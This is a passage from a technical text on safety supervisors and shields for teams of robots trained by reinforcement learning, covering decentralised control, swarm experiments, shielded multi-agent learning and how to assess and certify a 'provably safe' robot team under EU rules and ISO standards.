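Robots can supply the missing information by announcing their "start" and "leave" events, which lets every supervisor determine whether another robot is out. They don't have to announce "enter", because the rule doesn't depend on it. If the messages arrived instantly, the separate supervisors would be as permissive as a central one. With delays, two robots can both start before either hears from the other.

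A token avoids this. Only the robot that holds the token may start, and it may pass the token on only when it is Away. Each supervisor can then decide from its own events and the handovers it takes part in. A late message makes a robot wait but never lets two robots out at once, as long as a handover can't duplicate the token. As with taking turns, an urgent parcel may have to wait, and if the token is lost, no robot can start.

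When a specification is not co-observable, there may be no single most permissive co-observable specification within it. For example, if the robots at the crossing exchange no messages, one safe solution never lets robot 2 start, and another never lets robot 1 start. Both solutions are co-observable, but their union is not, because it allows either robot to start first and neither supervisor can tell whether the other robot has already started. An engineer has to choose between the two solutions.

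Tripakis (2004), in *Undecidable Problems of Decentralized Observation and Control on Regular Languages*, and Thistle (2005), in *Undecidability in Decentralized Supervision*, showed that the general problem of finding decentralised nonblocking supervisors that keep a plant within a specification is undecidable. No algorithm can take an arbitrary plant, specification and list of what each supervisor observes and controls, and always determine correctly whether such supervisors exist.

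Individual designs can still be checked. If the engineer limits each supervisor to, say, five states, a program can in principle try every combination and test the resulting closed loop. But the undecidability result implies that no program can calculate in advance how many states would always be enough. In practice it is easier to choose a communication scheme, such as the token, and prove that it works.

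### Synthesised supervisors on robot swarms

Experiments at the University of Sheffield show how far supervisors can scale when each covers only one robot. In 2016, Lopes and colleagues tested local modular supervisors on four tasks with two kinds of small robot, the e-puck and the simpler Kilobot. They ran ten trials for each task and type of robot, 50 in all:

| Task | Robots | Result |
|---|---|---|
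| Segregation: followers group around leaders of different colours | 42 Kilobots; 26 e-pucks | Robots separated as intended |
| Aggregation: robots gather in one place | 40 e-pucks | Working robots gathered in all trials |
| Object clustering: robots push objects together | 5 e-pucks, 20 objects | Similar to the original version of the controller, which was not synthesised |
| Group formation: each leader gathers equal numbers of two follower types, give or take one | 600 Kilobots | Groups formed as intended |

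In half of the aggregation trials, one to three robots stopped responding. The rest of the swarm still gathered, because no robot's supervisor depended on any other specific robot. For segregation and group formation, Lopes and colleagues confirmed the result by visual inspection, noting that 600 robots are difficult to monitor continuously.

The group formation task shows how a swarm can meet a collective requirement with local rules. The specification that keeps a leader's group balanced has three states: balanced, one blue follower too many and one green follower too many. In the last two, the leader may make offers only to followers of the colour its group lacks. The number of states does not grow with the swarm. But the proof covers only the sequence of events on one robot, so it does not establish that a message arrives, that two robots won't collide or that every follower finds a leader.

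*Probabilistic Supervisory Control Theory (pSCT) Applied to Swarm Robotics* (2017), by the same group, added probabilities to the supervisors so that a designer can make some enabled events more likely than others. The 2016 robots chose among enabled events with equal probability. The 2017 experiments used 25 and 100 robots. In 2020, the group introduced events shared between robots, so an event on one robot can also change the state of another robot's supervisor.

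The Sheffield group synthesised these controllers rather than training them by reinforcement learning. The 2016 study came closest to using learning in object clustering, where the wheel speeds came from an evolutionary search in earlier work. The supervisor determined which pair of speeds the robot used for each sensor reading.

### Why separate masks lose safe joint actions

Research on learned multi-agent policies has mostly used shields instead of supervisors. The agents usually act together in fixed time steps, so a central shield checks their joint action. Dividing this shield into one mask per robot causes a loss even with perfect information.

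When both robots at the crossing are Away, the only unsafe joint action is the one in which both start:

| | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 starts |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 waits** | safe | safe |
| **Robot 1 starts** | safe | unsafe |

If the robots choose independently, any action in robot 1's mask can occur together with any action in robot 2's. To permit all three safe cells in this table, each mask would have to include both starting and waiting, which would also permit the unsafe cell, where both robots start. Separate masks that rule out the unsafe cell can therefore permit at most two of the safe ones, by letting one robot start or wait and requiring the other to wait.

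The loss grows with the number of robots. When ten robots are all Away, they have 11 safe joint actions, in which either all of them wait or exactly one starts. Separate masks still permit only two of these, and only if the designer decides in advance which robot may start. Otherwise, each mask has to be safe against everything the other robots might do, so the only joint action left is for all ten to wait.

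### Shields for parts of the map

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a central shield and a divided one. Their central shield replaces an unsafe joint action with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. Each agent whose action it changes receives a penalty, so the policy can learn from the correction. On their grid maps, they could not synthesise this shield for more than two agents.

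"Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" uses factored shields, each of which covers part of the map rather than a particular agent. In the grid experiments, each part is a block of three by three cells. A shield checks the joint action of all the agents in its block. An agent can cross into another block only if the shield on one side allows its departure and the shield on the other allows its arrival. Otherwise, it stays where it is. The size of each shield depends on how many agents it can handle at once, not on the size of the whole team.

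Two agents trained to reach their targets on four maps with CQ-learning, in which agents take each other into account only where conflicts occur. The table gives average results after 1,000 training episodes. Neither kind of shield allowed a collision.

| Map | Reward without shield | Collisions without shield | Reward, central shield | Reward, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.53 | 0.40 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
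| Pentagon | 88.96 | 0.20 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 30.38 | 0.90 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | 84.78 | 0.30 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

On the MIT map, agents scored 36 points less with factored shields than with a central one. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that factored shields can lead to worse policies because agents lose time when they change shields. Lost time cannot explain most of this gap, because the agents took only 1.6 more steps with factored shields and each step loses them 1 point. Collisions with walls, which lose them 10 points each, might explain the rest.

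With four agents in a larger navigation task, factored shields again prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times when their routes formed a cross and 14,419 times when they had to swap sides. In the side-swapping task, the unshielded agents earned more reward than the shielded ones, presumably because moving through other agents is faster than waiting for them to clear the way.

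They also tried raising the penalty for collisions instead of using a shield. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns without any information about the others, the higher penalty did not eliminate collisions. On two maps, the agents learned to give up on their targets to avoid the penalty.

### Shields that follow the robots

Factored shields can stop agents at borders unnecessarily. Suppose one agent is following another that is about to cross into the next block. The shield for their current block has no information about whether the next shield will let the front agent in. It must allow for the front agent staying where it is, so it stops the one behind.

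*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removes the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach within k steps. When agents come close, their shields merge into one that checks their joint action, and it splits again when they move apart. The program computes these shields as the agents move. On grid maps with four agents, both kinds of shield prevented all collisions, and the dynamic shields led to shorter routes.

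They then tested up to twelve agents in a simulation with continuous positions and momentum, where the agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. All the policies in this table used MADDPG, which trains the agents together but lets each act on its own observations. The barrier functions are filters like those used for single robots, adapted to several agents.

| Agents | Dynamic shields: reward, collisions | Penalties only: reward, collisions | Barrier functions: reward, collisions |
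|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −77, 0 | −84, 1.3 | −75, 0 |
| 8 | −112, 0 | −119, 10.0 | −118, 0 |
| 12 | −129, 0 | −141, 38.2 | −138, 0 |

The shields had a correct model of the agents' motion in this experiment, and the agents had an action for braking. In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the brake and had a neural network learn the motion model. The safety rate then stayed above 90% with four and eight agents but did not reach 100%. They calculate this rate per time step, so 90% would mean a collision in one step out of ten. (The formula in the paper counts the steps with collisions, so it presumably gives the opposite of the reported rate.)

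Even with a correct model, looking k steps ahead does not fully guarantee safety. Xiao and colleagues prove that the agents stay safe while a shield lasts, but not that the next shield can still prevent a collision from the state in which the current one expires. At the crossing, a lookahead that was too short let robot 2 start when it was already too late. The method also loses its advantage when all agents gather in one place, because their shields merge into a central one.

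### Shields that assume something about the others

A shield may need an assumption about a neighbour. When two cars drive in a row, for example, a car can keep its distance from the car in front, but it cannot prevent the car behind from hitting it. If a collision can bring a car to a sudden halt, its shield cannot guarantee anything about its distance to the car in front.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) solves this with assume-guarantee reasoning. The method first computes a shield that keeps the rearmost car from hitting the car ahead, whatever that car does. It then computes a shield for the next car, assuming that nothing hits that car from behind, and continues in this way up the line. Each proof uses only guarantees already established, so the argument is not circular. Once the shields are in place,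 the cars do not have to communicate.

They also criticise the two earlier approaches, arguing that factored shields save little if many agents interact and that dynamic shields with a limited lookahead do not guarantee safety indefinitely.

Dividing the shield made synthesis much faster. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, after 12 hours, when the program had completed less than 3% of the work. When they reduced the maximum permitted distance between cars from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. A shield for one car with the full 200 metres took 6.5 seconds, and because all the cars are alike, the researchers could reuse it for nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten.

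The same structure simplified training. With no collisions from behind, each car is affected only by the cars ahead, so a program can train the policies one at a time from front to back. The score in this experiment is the sum of the distances between cars, so lower is better. Shielded cars that chose at random averaged 71,871, and the best policies trained one at a time reached 26,435. A single shielded policy for all nine cars hardly improved on random choices.

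An unshielded policy trained with MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent method, reached a cost of 16,854, but its cars drove very close together, at the risk of crashing. Other MAPPO runs often had costs above 100,000, mostly from penalties for unsafe states. The shielded cars, with a cost of 26,435, had no violations in the evaluation. Part of the difference between 26,435 and 16,854 therefore comes from keeping the cars safe, though training each car to minimise only its own cost may also contribute.

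In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, computing the separate shields took less than a second. The policies trained one after another had a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a shielded central policy and 291 for unshielded MAPPO. In both cases, Brorholt and colleagues chose the guarantees by hand. The guarantees must also be ordered so that none depends on a later one, which may not be possible for two robots at a crossing.

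### Contracts between robots

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, June 2026) allows agents to depend on one another in both directions. A contract gives each agent an obligation, written as a temporal formula, and the obligations together must imply the safety requirement. Each agent's mask may rely on the other agents meeting their obligations.

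Such circular assumptions can be worthless. If robot 1 behaves safely only as long as robot 2 does, and the reverse, neither fact proves that either of them will. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking the whole contract at once:

1. Combine the model of the environment with an automaton for each obligation.
2. Start with all the combined states, and remove every state in which some agent has broken its obligation.
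3. Remove every state that has no suitable set of masks. The masks are suitable if each contains at least one action and every combination of permitted actions leads only to remaining states.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing changes. The contract passes if the initial state remains.

Safety again follows by induction, because the agents start in a remaining state and every combination of actions their masks permit leads to another remaining state. The agents do not need to communicate while they act, provided each can work out its current mask from its own observations.

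At the crossing, a contract could require robot 2 to wait. Robot 1's mask can then include "start", which it would have to exclude if it had to be safe against every choice by robot 2. This recovers the joint action in which robot 1 starts and robot 2 waits. A contract could also require the robots to take turns or, if both can observe both parcels, give priority to the more urgent parcel.

Even with a contract, the masks at any moment form a rectangle, so they permit at most two of the three safe joint actions. The contract determines which two, and this choice can change from state to state. A central shield could leave the choice to the policy.

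Before training, a program generates many possible contracts and keeps those that pass the check. During training, another program tries them for a few episodes at a time and increasingly uses the ones with the highest team reward. It switches only between episodes, so each episode runs under one contract that passed the check. Adalat and colleagues prove that the best safe policy remains available if at least one contract in the collection permits it, but not that training will find that contract or policy.

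They tested the method on six simulated tasks, five with two learning agents and one with three. In the three-agent task, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while the third runs through. For safety, the runner must always have a way back until an agent reaches the goal. Without a contract, a holder could leave its plate at any time, so the runner's mask has to keep it out of the doorways. The contract requires the holders to stay on their plates, so the runner can go through.

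For three of the six tasks, including this one, no set of ordinary separate masks can enforce the chosen safety requirement. In the other three, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields and came close to the reward of a shielded central policy. Adalat and colleagues show these rewards only as learning curves, from three runs per setting.

Finding the contracts may limit the method more than training does. For a platoon with two controlled cars, the program checked 12,001 contracts, of which 22 passed. For two warehouse robots, 16 out of 1,369 passed. The check also requires a combined model of all the agents, with an extra automaton for each, so it is still subject to the exponential growth that made central shields impractical. Contracts remove the need for a central computer while the robots are working, but the experiments do not show that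 they can be computed for a team of ten.

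## Judging the certificate

A supplier may describe a supervised team of robots as provably safe. Anyone judging that claim needs to see the whole theorem, including its assumptions, because the theorem may be false if one of them is missing.

### The full statement

Let G be the plant, with initial state q₀ and transition function δ. Let S be the supervisor and F the set of forbidden states. Write L(π, S, G) for the strings that the closed loop can produce when a policy π picks its events from the masks that S provides. The certificate is the statement

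for every policy π and every string s in L(π, S, G), δ(q₀, s) ∉ F.

For the two fast robots, it means that no run of the nine-state model that begins with both robots Away reaches (Crossing, Crossing), whatever policy picks from the mask. This covers physical robots only under six assumptions:

1. The robots begin in the situation that q₀ represents.
2. Every sequence of events that the robots can produce is also a run of the plant.
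3. The supervisor receives the events it depends on, in the right order and in time.
4. A controllable event happens only if the program has sent the command for it.
5. The program computes the same masks as S, and no command reaches a robot by another route.
6. Every physical situation that must never happen corresponds to a state in F.

The second assumption allows the model to be crude. Alshiekh and colleagues require their model of the environment to cover everything the real process can do, but the model may be finite even if the real process has infinitely many states.

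The engineer computes the supervisor S before anyone chooses the policy π, so the same supervisor covers every policy. A supplier's report of 10,000 simulated episodes without a collision covers only one policy in those 10,000 runs.

### What the supervisor proves

Suppliers often combine several claims under the word "safe". An assessor should separate them:

| Claim | Does the supervisor prove it? | What else is needed | Evidence to ask for |
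|---|---|---|---|
| The robots avoid the forbidden states | Yes, in the model | The six assumptions, for real robots | The plant, the list of forbidden states and a check by a second tool |
| The supervisor disables nothing unnecessarily | Yes, if it is maximally permissive | Labels and cells that are not over-cautious | The reason for each disabled event, such as a path to a forbidden state |
| The robots can complete the task | Yes, if it is nonblocking | Marked states that really mean "task complete" | The list of marked states and a check of all supervisors together |
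| The robots do complete the task | No | A policy or an extra rule that ensures progress | Completion rates and the longest wait of each robot |
| The policy earns a good reward | No | Training with the mask on | A comparison with the best reward possible under the supervisor |
| The robots are physically safe | No | The six assumptions and protection against hazards outside the model | A risk assessment, braking tests, fault tests and event logs |

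The third and fourth claims are easy to confuse, but a nonblocking supervisor still allows a policy that never lets robot 2 go.

### Reviewing the controllable labels

The assessor should begin with the division of events into controllable and uncontrollable, because the check with a second tool relies on it. For each controllable event, the supplier should explain what physically prevents it, how long this takes in the worst case, and what happens if the radio link fails.

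The answers should come from measurements in bad conditions. With the braking figures used so far, a robot at 2 metres per second needs 3 metres to stop. If a wet floor halves its deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1 + 4 = 5 metres. If the robot reports its approach 4 metres before the crossing, "enter" is controllable only on a dry floor. The supplier must then either keep the floor dry or label the event uncontrollable.

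The model may also omit an uncontrollable event. The buffer rules in Raman and colleagues' example look reasonable until robot 2 breaks down. Maintenance staff can often name missing events, such as people pushing stalled robots out of the way by hand.

### Verifying the closed loop with a second tool

An error in the synthesis tool could produce a wrong supervisor, so a different program should verify the result. This is much easier than synthesis. The program starts in the initial state, follows every transition that the plant can make and the supervisor allows, and lists the states it reaches. It then confirms that:

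- none of these states is forbidden;
- the supervisor never disables an uncontrollable event that the plant can execute;
- every state on the list has a path to a marked state.

For the crossing, the search finds five states and six transitions, which an assessor can check by hand. If there are several supervisors, the program must run them together, because individually correct supervisors can still block each other. Confirming that the supervisor is maximally permissive takes more work, since the second tool has to repeat the synthesis and compare the two closed loops.

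The second tool should read the engineer's original plant and list of forbidden states. If it reads a version that the synthesis tool has already processed, it may inherit the error it is supposed to find. It is also worth testing the tool on a supervisor with a deliberate mistake, such as one that never disables "start₂". If the check works, the tool will report a run like "start₁, start₂, enter₁, enter₂".

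### Testing whether the code matches the automaton

A correct automaton does not help if the robots' code does not implement it. Lopes and colleagues generated their swarm code automatically for this reason, but programmers usually still write the code that turns sensor readings into events and commands into movement.

An automatic test can put the program in each state of the supervisor, feed it every event possible there and compare the new mask with the automaton's. Zielinski's supervisor for the car plant has 4,878 transitions, so a computer could test them all quickly. Some errors, such as a counter overflow, appear only after a long run, so the test should also feed long random sequences of events to both the program and the automaton and compare their masks after each event.

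The assessor also has to look for commands that bypass the supervisor. Remote controls and maintenance modes are likely places to find them.

### Injecting faults

The next check is to break things on purpose, first in a simulator and then with real robots at low speed. At the crossing, the assessor could try these faults:

| Fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The policy requests "start₂" when the mask excludes it | The program sends no command |
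| The report "leave₁" never arrives | "start₂" stays disabled |
| Robot 1 loses power on the crossing | "start₂" stays disabled |
| The supervisor's computer restarts while robot 1 is out | Both "start" events stay disabled until the program has confirmed where the robots are |
| An old copy of "leave₁" arrives after robot 1 has set off again | The program ignores the copy and raises an alarm |

The restart tests the assumption about the initial state. A program that always restarts in "both Away" would let robot 2 start even if robot 1 is on the crossing.

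The old copy of "leave₁" is dangerous for a similar reason. It moves the two-state supervisor from "one robot out" to "both Away", which enables "start₂". The supervisor cannot detect the mistake because it does not distinguish Approaching from Crossing. The nine-state plant distinguishes them and has no "leave₁" transition while robot 1 is Approaching, so checking the report against the plant would catch the mistake in that state. If robot 1 is already Crossing, the plant allows "leave₁", and only a sequence number on the message can show that the report is old.

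### Logging events that the model calls impossible

Once the robots are in use, a monitor should follow the full plant automaton as well as the smaller supervisor. It should log every event that has no transition from the current state.

One such event refutes the model, because the second assumption concerns every sequence of events. If a sensor gave a false report and the robots moved correctly, the plant may be right, but the third assumption is wrong. In both cases the certificate no longer covers the run. The robots should stop, if they can do so safely, until the engineers find the cause.

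A clean log is much weaker evidence. If each event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating the model, independently of the others, a log of 30,000 events would still contain no violations about 5% of the time. The monitor also cannot log what the sensors don't report. A separate camera above the crossing could catch some of the events they miss.

### When disabling sometimes fails

The fourth assumption is never perfectly true of hardware. Suppose the mechanism that blocks disabled events fails once in 10,000 uses, the robots use it 1,000 times a day, and failures are independent. In ten days they use it 10,000 times, so the probability of at least one failure is

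1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63.

A mechanism that works 99.99% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of failing at least once within ten days and a 95% chance within thirty days.

The theorem is still true, but it covers only runs in which no assumption fails. The probability that the robots reach a forbidden state is at most the probability that at least one assumption fails, and may be much lower. If one failure in twenty puts both robots on the crossing, the probability that this happens is about 5% over ten days and 84% over a year.

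Labelling "start" uncontrollable would not solve the problem here, because synthesis would then return an empty supervisor. The engineer needs more reliable hardware. At 1,000 uses a day, keeping the probability of any failure in a year below 1% requires a mechanism that fails at most about once in 36 million uses. Testing alone can't establish such a low rate, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 109 million uses without a failure, or about 300 years.

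A second mechanism helps only if it fails independently of the first. If each fails once in 10,000 uses, both fail together once in 100 million, and the yearly probability of a joint failure is about 0.4%. But if 1% of the failures have a cause that affects both, such as the failure of a shared power supply, the yearly probability is about 31%. The supplier should therefore explain what the two mechanisms have in common.

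Failures can also cluster. Suppose a radio fault begins once in a million uses and then makes the next 100 attempts to disable an event fail. The average is still one failure in 10,000, so the average alone is not enough to distinguish this case from the earlier one. But the chance of any failure within ten days is now only about 1%, and when the fault does occur, the robots have no protection for almost two and a half hours.

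### What happens after a change

A certificate belongs to one plant, one supervisor and one list of forbidden states. This table shows which changes require a new synthesis:

| Change | Does the safety proof still hold? | Can the robots still complete the task? | New synthesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is new or retrained | Yes | Yes | No |
| An equivalent robot replaces an old one | Yes, if its labels are the same | Yes, if its labels are the same | No |
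| The team gets an additional robot | No, the model does not include it | Unknown | Yes |
| A passage closes | Yes | Perhaps not | Only if the nonblocking check fails |
| A passage opens | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Better brakes make an event controllable | Yes | Yes | Only to gain more freedom |
| Heavier loads make an event uncontrollable | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Yes |

Retraining still requires a few checks. A larger network may take longer to compute an action, and the delay can change which events are controllable. The new network may also list its actions in a different order, so the program masks the wrong ones. If the program compares the final command with the mask before sending it, this mismatch cannot cause an unsafe action. The performance tests have to start again because the certificate never covered performance.

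Adding a robot is different because the old supervisor has no events for it. A third robot at the crossing could start at any time without changing the supervisor's state. The rule "one robot out at a time" also works for three robots, but the engineer has to add the third robot to the model and prove the rule again.

Replacing a robot with a different kind may not require new synthesis. Lopes and colleagues ran the same segregation supervisors on two kinds of robot, since both had the hardware for the task. At the crossing, the assessor would still have to measure the new robot's stopping distance.

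Closing a passage only removes runs from the plant, so the robots cannot reach any new forbidden state, but they may lose their only way home. Opening a passage adds runs that the proof does not cover. When the engineer installs a new supervisor, either the robots must be in its initial state, or the program must confirm that synthesis kept their current state and start the supervisor from there.

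### Legal certification

A mathematical certificate is a theorem about an automaton, and anyone with the files can check it. In legal certification, the manufacturer assesses a machine's risks, demonstrates that the machine meets the legal requirements and takes responsibility for it. The theorem can be part of the evidence, but certification also covers hazards that the automaton leaves out, such as sharp edges, fire and electric shock.

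From 20 January 2027, the European Union's main rules for machines will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. It has a special category for safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and a similar category for such systems when they are built into a machine. Manufacturers cannot approve these systems themselves, because every permitted procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products.

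For a supervised team, the classification depends on which component performs the safety function. A fixed, synthesised supervisor seems to belong in another of the regulation's categories, "logic units to ensure safety functions". A manufacturer may assess a logic unit internally if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must take part. A policy that only chooses among enabled events does not seem to perform a safety function.

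This changes if the supervisor depends on a learned component. Suppose a neural network produces the report "leave₁" from camera images of the crossing. A wrong report could cause a collision, so the network is part of the safety function even though the supervisor is not learned. It is less clear whether a network that no longer changes after training counts as "self-evolving", because the regulation's list of definitions does not include the term.

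Several of the European Union's requirements for control systems correspond to assumptions of the certificate:

- Faults in the hardware or logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and neither must a failed wireless connection.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
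- Such a machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must remain available for a year.
- A log of the versions of safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

A supervised policy suits the second requirement because it can keep learning while the supervisor's rules stay fixed. A program like Dony's, which learns its own prohibitions, would be harder to justify.

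The legal test for a changed machine also differs from the mathematical one. Someone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties, unless they are a non-professional user changing their own machine. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain further protective measures. A map change that the manufacturer planned for may therefore need a new synthesis without being a substantial modification.

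The rules for learned safety functions are still changing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The 2026 regulation also explains that an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only to optimise performance or automate work do not count. This supports the distinction between a policy that saves time and a network that detects whether the crossing is empty.

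### Standards for industrial robots

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, and new editions of both came out in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, which it calls an "incomplete machine". It has clauses on fault detection, limits on stopping time and distance, and verification and validation. These matter for the controllable labels, and a supplier who has followed them should have measurements to show.

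A team of robots has safety requirements beyond each robot meeting Part 1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers robot applications and cells, with clauses on operating modes for several robots and on simultaneous motion. A supplier with a cell like Wete and colleagues' four-robot welding cell should refer to both parts.

Part 1 of the ISO standard excludes airborne robots and service robots in places the public can access. It therefore does not cover the drones of Burns and colleagues or a delivery robot that serves visitors in a hospital.

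Even where the standard applies, a product that meets it is presumed to conform to the EU machinery regulation only if the standard is a harmonised one listed in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers. The assessor should ask which edition and clauses the supplier used, then look up that edition in the Official Journal.
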